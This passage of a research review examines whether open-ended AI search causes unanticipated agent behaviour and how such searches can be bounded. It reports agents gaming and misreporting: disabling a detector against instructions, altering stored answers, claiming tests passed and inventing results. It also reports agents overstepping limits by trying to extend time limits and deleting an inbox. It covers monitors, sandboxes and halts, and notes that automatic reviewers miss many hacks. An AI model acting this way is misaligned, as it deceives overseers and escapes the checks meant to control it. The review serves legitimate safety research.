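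An archive can also contribute to a welcome surprise. In 2014 the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled simulated optics experiments and stored useful arrangements for reuse. Krenn expected the available components to produce quantum entanglement (a link between particles) in at most nine dimensions, but the program found an arrangement that produced it in ten. It had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know about and nobody had applied to entanglement. Only the result was unexpected, since the program could do nothing except combine simulated components.

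### The AI Scientist during its runs

The AI Scientist wrote and ran its own code, and its first version was barely isolated from the rest of the computer. Lu and colleagues report that in one run the code kept starting new copies of itself until a person stopped it. In another, the agent saved its model after every training step and used nearly a terabyte of storage. When experiments exceeded their time limit, it sometimes tried to extend the limit instead of making the code faster. It also occasionally loaded software libraries unfamiliar to the team.

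The developers told Dharna and colleagues that the agent sometimes tried "sneaky ways" to run its code for longer, and they count the self-copying code as one of these. An ordinary programming mistake would explain the self-copying just as well, because the code crashed and gained nothing. The storage problem also looks like carelessness. The attempts to extend the time limit are more worrying, because the agent had run into a restriction and tried to change it.

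The agent sometimes invented results too. An early prompt required it always to include an ablation study, which tests what each part of a method contributes. The computing budget did not always allow for one, and the agent sometimes made up an entire table of results. Lu and colleagues solved this by telling it to report only results it had observed, though it still often invented other details, such as the hardware it had used.

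Some of the unanticipated actions were useful. The team had forgotten to create a results folder in one template, and the agent found and fixed the error in every run that produced a paper. It could do this because it was free to edit the code, which also allowed it to tamper with its time limit.

Little of this behaviour seems to depend on the agent choosing its own research idea. An agent assigned the same experiment would have had the same time limit and the same freedom to edit code. The AI Scientist's archive stores ideas and reviews, so it does not reward unusual commands. Choosing ideas could still have contributed indirectly if the agent tended to pick experiments that were too large for the time limit. Testing this would require assigning the same ideas to other agents.

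### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program in which coding agents rewrite their own code. It starts with one agent and keeps an archive of every new version that can still edit code. It picks versions from the archive to modify further, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Weak versions keep a small chance of selection because they may lead to better ones. The scores come from fixed coding benchmarks, so the program combines an archive from open-endedness research with a fixed objective. Over 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on one benchmark, SWE-bench, rose from 20 to 50 per cent.

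The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had a fault that the search did not create. When its context became very long, the model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and they had all passed, when it had run none. Zhang and colleagues used the search to look for a remedy. Each new agent attempted three tasks. On each task, it earned one point if a detector found no invented tool use and a second if it had also used real tools throughout.

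One agent reached an average score of 1.67 by reducing the problem. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after two modifications, but it had disabled the detection and left the problem in place, despite an instruction not to change that part of the code. A search that kept only the highest scorer would have discarded the first agent. The archive kept both, so people could still find the one that had made real progress.

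The detector's code was hidden from the agents during this experiment. Zhang and colleagues found that such hacking was more frequent when the agents could see the code. An agent's knowledge of its evaluator therefore affects its behaviour, whether or not the search is open-ended.

A version without an archive, which always modified the latest agent, performed worse on both coding benchmarks. Counting how often each version hacks its objective would directly measure the archive's effect on this behaviour.

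### The same behaviour on fixed tasks

Searches with fixed objectives have produced very similar incidents. Alex Novikov, who worked on FunSearch, told Dharna and colleagues that some of its programs interfered with the check on their answers, and that one altered the stored correct answer. Novikov suspects the risk is especially high when a language model writes code that is then run to evaluate it. The AI Scientist and the Darwin Gödel Machine also work this way, so their unanticipated behaviour may have more to do with running code than with open-endedness.

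Fixed objectives can also cause trouble outside software. Researchers trained a neural network to keep the plasma stable in a fusion reactor. It succeeded by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. No one had thought to forbid this because any engineer would have known to avoid it. After the physicists asked the team not to use this strategy again, the team retrained the network without access to those coils.

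A case from the video game NetHack hints that exploration itself can increase the risk of unanticipated behaviour. Klissarov and colleagues trained an agent to reach a character called the Oracle, deep in a dungeon, and gave it an extra reward for whatever a language model rated as progress. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, but mostly by a trick on the first level. It made itself hallucinate, which changed the appearance of nearby monsters at random, and the game counted a monster that looked like the Oracle as the real one. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole, and Klissarov and colleagues suspected that their agent did because it explored more effectively. If they are right, better exploration exposes more loopholes even when people have set the goal.

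Lessons saved from one task can carry a way of gaming the evaluator into another. In *Beyond Final Scores*, seven models worked on 36 tasks with fixed scoring rules. In one experiment, each model wrote down lessons from a completed task and then attempted other tasks with and without them. The lessons often helped. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored zero in 13 of 57 runs without them and in none with them. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had recorded a way of satisfying an evaluator as if it were a useful technique. When it applied this to a task about speeding up a cryptographic function, its best score rose by 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the function ran no faster. An archive in an open-ended search could pass on a false success in the same way, but in this case people had set both tasks.

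### False reports on assigned research

The largest set of cases comes from research directions that people supplied. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. Nine agents each worked on all 15 directions, producing 135 papers in total. The agents had the success conditions and the rules of conduct in advance.

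None of the papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. The description did not match the code in 90 papers, reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not done. Many papers had more than one of these faults.

The check was strict. According to *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which analyses the same papers, a language model graded each paper four times against a list of criteria, and a paper failed if it missed a single one. But even when Lee and colleagues required papers to meet only 90 per cent of the integrity criteria, six of the nine agents had no paper that passed.

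Under the strict rule, GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents never passed. GPT-6 Astra was also the grader, so its lead may be partly due to bias toward its own work.

Lee and colleagues read through 64 of the runs to find what went wrong. In 58, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. In 34, it noticed that it had not met a requirement but carried on, and in 21 it narrowed the assignment without permission. Claude Fable 5, for example, left four planned experiments out of its schedule. It then wrote a program to check for missing results using the same incomplete schedule, so the program reported that all 41 experiments were finished. This looks more like poor checking than an attempt to deceive, and the integrity check can't always distinguish the two.

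About half of these directions were exploratory, such as finding out where a method breaks down, and had no single number to improve. Comparing integrity failures between the two halves might show whether the lack of a score matters, although the directions also differ in subject and difficulty.

Lee and colleagues also measured the association between running time and the share of integrity criteria passed among each agent's runs. On a scale from −1 to 1, it was −0.02, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.18. An agent's longer runs were therefore not clearly less honest than its shorter ones, but 15 papers per agent are too few to rule out a modest effect.

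### Did open-endedness cause any of this?

Dharna and colleagues conclude that reward hacking is not specific to one kind of algorithm because similar tricks recur. So open-endedness is not necessary for reward hacking, but it could still make it more common. To test this, researchers would have to vary how open-ended the search is and keep everything else the same.

Few studies come close to isolating the effect of open-endedness, and many other factors affect the results. *Into the Unknown* found large differences between models, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents hacked more when they could see the detector. In preliminary tests, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Autoresearch* that agents rarely hacked when their instructions explicitly prohibited it. The AI Scientist and an agent on a fixed task usually differ in most of these respects, so comparing their records reveals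 little about open-endedness.

The program around the model can make a large difference too. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, had one agent repeatedly rewrite another's code. The system kept a rewrite only if the new agent scored higher on data it could not see while working. In eight days the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven.

Srikanth and colleagues tested whether repeated selection by score produces agents that are better at gaming scores. They had the agents write small programs for graphics processors, a kind of task that had played no part in the selection. The agents saw how fast each program ran on its own. The researchers then checked how much of the speed gain remained when the program was part of a real training run, and counted reward hacking in 38 combinations of program and training run.

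| Agent | Share with reward hacking | Approximate number of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 per cent | 21 |
| After 47 rewrite attempts | 39 per cent | 15 |
| Final, after 85 attempts | 32 per cent | 12 |
| Built by people | 39 per cent | 15 |

The final agent also searched more broadly than the original. The original always worked on its best solution so far, whereas the final one divided its effort among five strategies and regularly continued its best solution under a different strategy. More diverse search coincided with less reward hacking but may not have caused it, because the rewrites also shortened the prompts and added a reminder to prefer solutions that would work on unseen data. Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which change was responsible. The drop was about nine cases in a single lineage, in which every agent had a fixed objective.

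Still, the study makes it hard to blame open-endedness on the basis of separate case reports. Changing the program around a model coincided with a 23-percentage-point difference in reward hacking, with no change in who set the goal. A gap of that size between an open-ended agent and one with a fixed objective could therefore come from ordinary differences in how people built them.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison. They had an agent create benchmarks for testing other research agents, and varied how much direction people gave it. With no direction, the agent chose the field, which ability to measure and the method. In other runs, people described the aim in one sentence, or wrote detailed instructions and selected source material. The model and the basic procedure stayed the same. Language-model judges checked every version of a benchmark on five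 criteria, including whether it was correct and its tasks were feasible.

The undirected run failed these checks more often. Its first version failed all five criteria, and only its fourth passed them all. But there was only one undirected run, and the runs with detailed instructions also had better source material. A failed check also doesn't necessarily mean that the agent did something unanticipated. A benchmark can fail because its tasks are too shallow, which is bad research but not a safety problem. Every run also had the same objective of making a valid benchmark that other agents would find difficult, so the experiment tests the effect of letting an agent choose its problem, but not the effect of rewarding novelty.

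*Heuresis* tested greedy, archive-based and divergent strategies on the same problems, so it could help show whether open-endedness caused the unanticipated behaviour. Comparing the number of confirmed fabrications per run across its six strategies would show whether the search method made a difference, but with only 40 cases in total, only a large difference would stand out.

### The missing experiment

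A better experiment would use three groups of agents with the same model, tools, permissions, budget and rules of conduct. Agents in the first group would choose their own questions, using an archive and an interestingness judge. The second group would receive the same questions as assignments. The third would receive human-written questions from the same field.

If agents that choose their questions take more unanticipated actions than agents assigned the same questions, something about the open-ended search itself is responsible. If those two groups take such actions equally often, but more often than agents given questions by humans, the cause is the kind of question that open-ended search produces. People could then reduce the risk by reviewing questions before agents start work. If the rate is the same in all three groups, the incidents probably come from the model, the instructions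 or the freedom to run code.

Giving every group the same permissions would hide one possible cause, because agents that choose their own problems may need a wider range of tools. The researchers should therefore repeat the experiment and give each group the permissions its work would normally require. A difference that appears only in the second round would be due to the permissions.

The designers would also have to list in advance the actions they expect. Otherwise, people who know that an agent is open-ended may find its actions more surprising. Reviewers who don't know which group a run belongs to could then mark every action not on the list and judge it harmful, harmless or useful. The AI Scientist's repair of the missing folder would count as unanticipated but useful.

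Automatic reviewers are not yet reliable enough to detect task hacking on their own. Li and colleagues tested language models on 169 records of agents that had hacked their tasks. The team had inserted the hacks in most of these records. A typical record had 264 commands, only one of which was part of the hack. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored about 65 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missed hacks and false accusations. If automatic reviewers miss more hacks in unfamiliar research, open-ended agents will look safer than they are.

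The number of runs needed to detect a difference depends on how common the behaviour is. Suppose that 2.5 per cent of runs with assigned questions contain a fabrication (the overall rate in *Heuresis*) and that open-ended search doubles this to 5 per cent. Detecting the difference with 80 per cent probability, at the 5 per cent significance level, would take about 900 runs per group. If the rates were 32 and 55 per cent, about 70 runs per group would be enough.

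2,700 runs would cost roughly $40,000 at The AI Scientist's price of about $15 per paper. But the figure of 2,700 assumes that runs are independent. Runs that share an archive aren't independent, because one false result can influence many later ones. The researchers would need many separate archives, and would need to compare whole searches instead of counting each experiment as separate evidence.

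## How can an open-ended search be bounded, and at what cost?

Nobody has yet measured how much risk open-endedness adds, so people who run these searches have to choose limits without that information. A limit can stop a search that would not end on its own, or keep it away from harmful actions, but it can also prevent useful discoveries.

### Budgets

The simplest bound is a fixed number of trials, hours or dollars. *Guided Safe Shooting* (2022), a method for learning control under safety constraints, runs MAP-Elites for a set number of evaluations, and AutoDiscovery caps its search at 500 hypotheses. A budget ends the search even if the agent misjudges its own progress.

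How well a limit bounds a search depends on its unit. A limit on trials doesn't limit what each trial can use, and The AI Scientist once filled nearly a terabyte of storage in one run. A limit on hours doesn't limit the number of agents, and OpenAI's 10,000 agents did about 100 years of combined work in 88 hours. A limit on spending covers both when their use is charged for, but it doesn't restrict free actions such as deleting files. The limit also has to be enforced where the agent can't change it, since The AI Scientist sometimes tried to extend its own time limit.

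A budget stops a search regardless of what remains to be found, and whoever sets it usually doesn't know whether the search will have run out of new results by then. Stopping after 20,000 iterations would have suited the original POET, but it would have cut off the enhanced version, which was still producing new obstacle courses at 60,000.

### Stopping when new finds become rare

Software testers have the same problem with fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to find errors. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues write in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* that "a fuzzer can literally run forever". They consider a policy of stopping when the coverage rate falls below a threshold, such as 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes.

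The Good–Turing estimate gives such rules a statistical basis. According to *STADS* (2018), which applies it to fuzzing, Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War. If φ₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once in r trials, then

probability that the next trial shows a new kind ≈ φ₁/r.

If an agent has run 500 trials and 40 kinds of result have each appeared exactly once, the next trial has about a 40/500 = 8 per cent chance of producing a new kind. This estimate comes from treating each of the 500 trials as if it had come last. Its result would then have been new only if no other trial had produced the same kind, which is true of 40 of the trials.

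If a new kind is worth $200 and the next trial has an estimated 8 per cent chance of finding one, that trial is worth about $16. If each trial costs $20, the agent should stop. If a new kind were worth $300, the next trial would be worth about $24 and the agent should continue. Somebody outside the search who knows what the finds are for has to set the value of a new kind.

*A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) gives a more general rule for surveys in which one sample can show several new features. Let K be the number of features found so far, M the estimated number of new ones in the next sample, h(k) the value of having found k features, and c the cost of a sample. The survey stops as soon as

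h(K + M) − h(K) ≤ c.

The value h may rise more slowly as discoveries accumulate, so the search can stop even if it keeps finding new kinds at the same rate. For example, an oncologist might value the tenth unexpected gene pair much more than the thousandth.

The estimate is unreliable after only a few trials. Suppose 90 per cent of trials show one common result and each of the others shows something unique. The first five trials then have a 59 per cent chance of all showing the common result, which would make the estimate zero although the true chance of something new is 10 per cent. *An interpretable Good–Turing restart criterion for k-means++* (2026), which uses the estimate to decide when to stop rerunning a clustering algorithm, warns that for this reason relying on it alone can end a search too soon. Requiring a minimum number of trials before stopping would help.

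A research agent also breaks the assumption that trials are independent samples from a fixed population, because it uses earlier finds to choose later trials. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies this problem in fuzzers that use feedback from earlier inputs. The chance of discovering a particular error rises during the run, so the usual estimators greatly underestimate the remaining risk. An engineer who trusts them may stop the search when it would need to run orders of magnitude longer to reach the intended level of risk. The paper proposes new estimators for such fuzzers, but research agents change their methods as well as their inputs.

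A search that avoids repeating itself can cause the opposite error. Suppose there are 100 kinds of experiment and the search never tries one twice. After 100 trials it has seen every kind once, so the estimate is 100 per cent even though nothing new is left. The estimate also stays at 100 per cent if the interestingness judge classes every experiment as a new kind, as it might with arithmetic on ever longer numbers.

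The same estimate can help with safety. *Dependency aware Residual Risk Analysis* (2026) explains that the chance that the next test reveals a bug is at most the chance that it reaches new code. Similarly, if 500 trials have been harmless and any harmful action would count as a new kind, the chance that the next trial is harmful is at most about 8 per cent. This bound is weak, and it may not hold if the search is adaptive.

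### Letting the agent decide to stop

Some research agents can end their own projects. In *Learning What to Investigate Next* (2026), a trained model decides at each step whether to send another work order to a fresh coding agent or to submit the current result and finish. If the model doesn't finish on its own, the project ends when it reaches a maximum number of steps.

*The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller called BRED. After each round of experiments, a language model reads the best solution so far and a log of earlier rounds, then chooses whether to start a new line of work, extend the best solution, refine it or stop.

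BRED's four main runs each had a budget of ten rounds, and it chose to stop in three of them. All three stops came in the last three rounds, when the program allows only refining or stopping. Before that, the prompt steers the model towards exploring or refining, and the program blocks stopping if the best solution has improved in either of the previous two rounds. The stops saved only 4 of the 40 budgeted rounds.

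The logs show what a simpler rule would have cost. Suppose the program had ended each run after three rounds in a row without improvement:

| Task | How the run ended | Best result under the three-round rule | Actual best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting (error, lower is better) | BRED stopped after 8 rounds | 0.4382, the baseline | 0.4172 |
| Classifying sentiment (accuracy) | BRED stopped after 9 | 94.95 per cent | 95.07 per cent |
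| Classifying images (accuracy) | Budget used up after 10 | 83.91 per cent | 84.63 per cent |
| Detecting depression from speech (F1 score out of 100) | BRED stopped after 9 | 59.94 | 60.19 |

The rule would have missed the best result every time. On sentiment the loss is only one sentence in a test set of 872, but on forecasting the run would have ended before BRED improved on the baseline.

BRED could measure its progress with a fixed score. In the forecasting run, one of its stated reasons for stopping was that its gains had shrunk to zero. An agent that collects new research directions has no such score, so these runs do not show that it would stop at the right time.

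Current agents may be more likely to stop too early than to continue forever. Srinivasan and Paragiri (2026), in *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents*, asked agents to improve a model of how much land burns in wildfires. The agents tended to accept the first mechanism that looked defensible and write their report after one shallow pass. A monitor outside the agent could reopen the run. In one case it made the agent try more combinations, but the agent still kept the baseline. The evidence comes from only a few runs, but it suggests that people will sometimes need to prevent early stopping as well as endless search.

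### A finite map

A fixed grid of cells limits the archive's size, so people can inspect all of it. For example, a grid of 50 topics and 20 methods holds at most 1,000 finds.

The search can end when it stops filling new cells, even if some stay empty. In *HMACE* (2026), a system that evolves methods for problems such as packing and route planning, the share of filled cells rose and then levelled off at a different point for each task. It levelled off earlier and at a lower share for packing and route planning than for the other tasks. *HMACE* suggests that the search can then shift from exploring to reusing what it has found.

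A grid keeps only one find per cell, and it can't record differences that nobody thought to include. Halving the intervals on both axes keeps more detail but produces four times as many cells to search and review. The grid also doesn't limit what an agent does to fill a cell, so an agent could fill the cell for "data storage, new method" by deleting somebody else's files.

### Minimal criteria

The minimal criterion that Lehman and Stanley suggested as a substitute for walls in the open maze can also bound a search. In *Revising The Evolutionary Computation Abstraction* (2010), they took the idea from natural evolution, where organisms live in very different ways but all have to survive and reproduce. Soros, Cheney and Stanley give an example in *How The Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (2016). In Chromaria, an artificial world, a creature can reproduce only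 after it has planted itself somewhere with colours similar to its own.

Requiring candidates to meet a minimal criterion before they can reproduce can help a search make discoveries. According to *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (2013), Lehman and Stanley's version of novelty search, which uses such a criterion, solved two maze tasks more consistently than ordinary novelty search or search towards a goal. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes and robots together. A robot could reproduce if it solved a maze, and a maze could reproduce if a robot solved it. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful routes through them.

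The 2013 paper also describes three drawbacks. Somebody has to know the domain well enough to choose the criterion. If no candidate meets it, the search has nothing to select on and becomes random. If the criterion is too strict, most altered copies fail and the search wastes its trials.

This waste grows quickly when a search has several criteria. If a candidate must pass five independent checks, with an 80 per cent chance of passing each, about 33 per cent of candidates pass all five, so 500 trials yield about 164 usable candidates. If the chance on each check is 50 per cent, only about 3 per cent pass all five, and the yield falls to about 16. One remedy is to start with a loose criterion and tighten it as the search improves.

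The timing of a safety check also matters. In a simulation, the program can run a candidate and then reject it, which keeps the search from building on a harmful candidate but doesn't prevent the first harmful trial. A research agent on a real computer needs a check before it acts, based on a prediction of what the action will do.

### Staying near known safe behaviour

Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting exploration to behaviour within a distance ε of known safe behaviour (an ε-neighbourhood). They also propose novelty budgets, which limit how much each artifact may differ from the previous one.

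These limits conflict with the novelty score. Suppose the four archived research directions in the earlier example are the known safe ones and ε is 1. The search then has to reject the more novel candidate, at (4,1), because it is 3.16 from the nearest safe one. A limit on each step is looser than a limit on total distance, because small steps add up. Twenty steps of 0.1 in a straight line take the search a distance of 2 from where it started.

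In some settings, an agent can extend the safe region as it learns. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes an algorithm that could, for example, guide a rover over rough ground. The rover estimates how safe nearby places are, with a margin of error, and goes only to places that are safe enough even by the pessimistic estimate and from which it can return safely. The paper proves that, for a chosen accuracy and probability of failure, the algorithm needs only a finite number of observations to explore everything it can safely reach. The proof depends on the margins being correct. Wider margins make unsafe visits less likely but exploration more cautious.

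Even then, the agent can miss a safe region that it can't reach from where it started. *GoSafe* (2021) addresses this problem in robot control, where such a region may contain a better solution. When local exploration has nothing left to add, GoSafe tries settings from anywhere in the space, but starts the robot only from safe conditions. For research agents, an unfamiliar field could be such a region. Research agents would also need a measure of distance that reflects danger, not just wording, because two questions with almost the same wording can differ greatly in how dangerous their answers are.

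In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) tested a constrained quality-diversity search. A simulated six-legged robot had to learn to walk in every direction while staying within two metres of the centre of a circular area. A learned model predicted where each new gait would take the robot, and the program tried only the most novel of the gaits that met its safety rule. If the robot left the area, the program used gaits it had already tested to bring the robot back.

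| Method | Steps outside the safe area | Resets to the starting position |
|---|---|---|
| Standard quality-diversity search | 908 | 54 |
| Search with a learned model but no safety rule | 1,040 | 114 |
| Search with a learned model and the safety rule | 1 | 0 |

The figures are averages over ten runs, each limited to 10,000 trials. The safe version also found slightly more kinds of gait than the version with a model but no safety rule. Lim and colleagues credit this to choosing the most novel gait each time, rather than to the safety rule.

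The rule probably hindered the search so little because it didn't ban any kind of gait. Walking left is unsafe at the left edge of the area but safe in the middle, so the robot could try the same gait later from a better position. The program also knew where the dangerous areas were. A research agent that must never produce a particular kind of result can't make that result acceptable by starting from a different position.

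### The forbidden-cells benchmark

Ecoffet and colleagues propose a harder test called Selective Discovery. It starts with a MAP-Elites archive and two lists of cells, one wanted and one forbidden. The search must find high-scoring solutions for every wanted cell without ever finding one for a forbidden cell. The search has access to both lists, and the researcher designs the rule for choosing which cells to build on.

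The proposed archive comes from work on "innovation engines", in which a program evolves images and an image classifier sorts them into cells such as types of animal or object. The wanted list might include several breeds of dog, and the forbidden list might include wolves. The search could use the meanings of the labels to avoid wolf-like images, but it may then lose useful starting points for evolving images of dogs.

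Forbidding some cells should also prevent discoveries in others, according to the stepping-stone argument, because successful lines of descent in MAP-Elites often pass through distant cells. If a line passes through ten cells chosen at random and 5 per cent of all cells are forbidden, the chance that it avoids every forbidden cell is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. In the other 40 per cent of cases, the search would have to find another route or miss the discovery.

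In a simpler version, novelty search must discover as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. Lim and colleagues did something close to this with their robot. Nobody seems to have published results for the full benchmark, in which the discovery itself is forbidden rather than the place where a robot tries it.

### People choose what to build on

A person can review what a search finds and decide which results it may use as parents. In *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution*, a person watched simulated robots in the maze tasks, selected promising ones, and chose whether to breed them directly, start a short novelty search from them or optimise them for a goal. This method was three to four times as efficient as novelty search alone, and eight to ten times faster in clock time.

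Human selection can increase discovery, but people get tired, so a typical session of interactive evolution lasts 10 to 20 generations. One of Picbreeder's best-known images, a skull, took 74 generations, which was possible because users built on one another's work. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest studying whether human selection also makes the results safer, which the maze experiment didn't test.

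AutoDiscovery takes about 75 seconds per hypothesis, so a run of 500 takes about 10.4 hours. The annotators in its evaluation typically spent a minute on each hypothesis, so one person would need 8.3 hours to review the whole run. At that rate, one reviewer could barely keep up with one agent, and a minute is not long for spotting a subtle danger.

Sheth and colleagues propose automatic monitors that screen everything and pass on only the worrying cases. If a monitor passes on 5 per cent of 500 hypotheses, the reviewer needs only 25 minutes to check them. But the reviewer never sees the dangerous cases that the monitor misses.

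### Sandboxes and outside halts

A sandbox is an isolated environment that keeps a program from affecting anything outside it. Unlike a minimal criterion, it does not require anyone to predict which ideas are dangerous, so it can stop an agent from deleting other people's files even if nobody foresaw the attempt.

How much a tight sandbox limits a search depends on the research. AutoDiscovery could work in one, since it needs only the uploaded data. Without internet access, Fujimura's agents could use only the datasets copied for them, so whoever copied the datasets would have partly chosen the questions.

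Results from a sandbox may also fail outside it. Ecoffet and colleagues think many near-term risks of open-ended search will come from moving agents from simulation into the real world. They suggest a simple rehearsal: evolve agents in POET's simulated world, change some of its physical constants and see whether the agents still work.

An outside halt stops an agent without relying on its cooperation. Sheth and colleagues describe an incident with OpenClaw, an agent that people can connect to their email and other accounts. A user had told it to ask before acting, but it lost that instruction when its context was shortened during a long task, and it began deleting the user's inbox. The user couldn't stop it remotely. An instruction in the agent's context is therefore a weak bound, even if the agent isn't trying to break it.

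The monitor built by Srinivasan and Paragiri has more control because it launches the agent and owns its terminal. It can stop or continue a run and reject the agent's preferred result. In one run, the top candidate for the wildfire model scored 0.6774 overall and another scored 0.6767, but the top candidate lowered the score for boreal forests by 0.086 and the other by only 0.004. The monitor's judge, a separate language model, therefore rejected the top candidate. This is one clear case, so it doesn't show how often the judge would be right.

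False alarms slow the search. If a monitor wrongly halts 1 per cent of trials, a run of 500 will have about five false alarms. If the run pauses for an hour each time until a person responds, a 10-hour run takes 15 hours. A less sensitive monitor would save time but miss more real problems, and even a correct halt can come after the damage is done.

### Can a search be fast, novel and safe?

Sheth and colleagues claim that open-ended AI faces a trilemma between speed, novelty and safety, in which "improving performance along any two dimensions necessarily degrades the third". They use "speed" to mean the rate at which the system produces artifacts. They call the trade-off structural but give no proof or controlled test.

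The example is again OpenClaw, which reportedly passed 300,000 users within 60 days of launch and whose public registry grew to more than 5,400 skills, add-ons that give the agent new abilities. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities in the registry. This is a good reason to worry about rapid growth, but without a comparison to a slower-growing or less novel registry, it can't show that the three goals must conflict.

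A weaker claim is easy to prove. Let X be everything a search could produce, S the part that a safety rule allows, and N(x) the novelty of an artifact x. Then

max N(x) over S ≤ max N(x) over X.

Limiting a search to safe artifacts can't raise the maximum novelty it could reach, but it doesn't lower that maximum if the most novel artifact is also safe. Real searches rarely reach the maximum, so a rule that directs them well can improve both safety and novelty. With the same number of trials, the walking robot became much safer and found slightly more gaits, so safety limits don't necessarily reduce novelty.

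A more convincing argument for the trilemma would start from limited review time. Suppose a reviewer works eight hours a day and needs 30 minutes to check an unfamiliar artifact but only 5 to check a familiar one. The reviewer can check 16 unfamiliar artifacts a day or 96 familiar ones. A laboratory that wants 96 unfamiliar artifacts a day has to hire five more reviewers or let 80 through unchecked. This conflict is real, but it comes from a shortage of reviewers, so more people or better tools would ease it.

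Sheth and colleagues conclude from their trilemma that developers should state how they balance the three goals, and should allow more freedom in art and games than in drug discovery. That advice makes sense even if the trade-off isn't strict.

Some people argue that open-ended systems need fewer constraints because groups of agents may develop cooperative behaviour and regulate themselves. Sheth and colleagues reply that coordination in a controlled setting may not last in a long, weakly constrained search, and that groups can also amplify failures. The reply is reasonable, but self-regulation could still help even if it is unreliable.

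Other critics argue that constraints on open-ended systems may not work, or may be so restrictive that they remove the benefits. Caution could also delay valuable science. Sheth and colleagues reply that they want early safety analysis rather than broad restrictions, and that finding risks early can prevent overregulation later. This addresses the delay but not whether constraints work, which Ecoffet and colleagues also leave open. They compare a society that shares all research freely, and may release dangerous discoveries, with one where a central agency decides what scientists may study, and which may make very few discoveries. They don't claim to know the best arrangement between the two.
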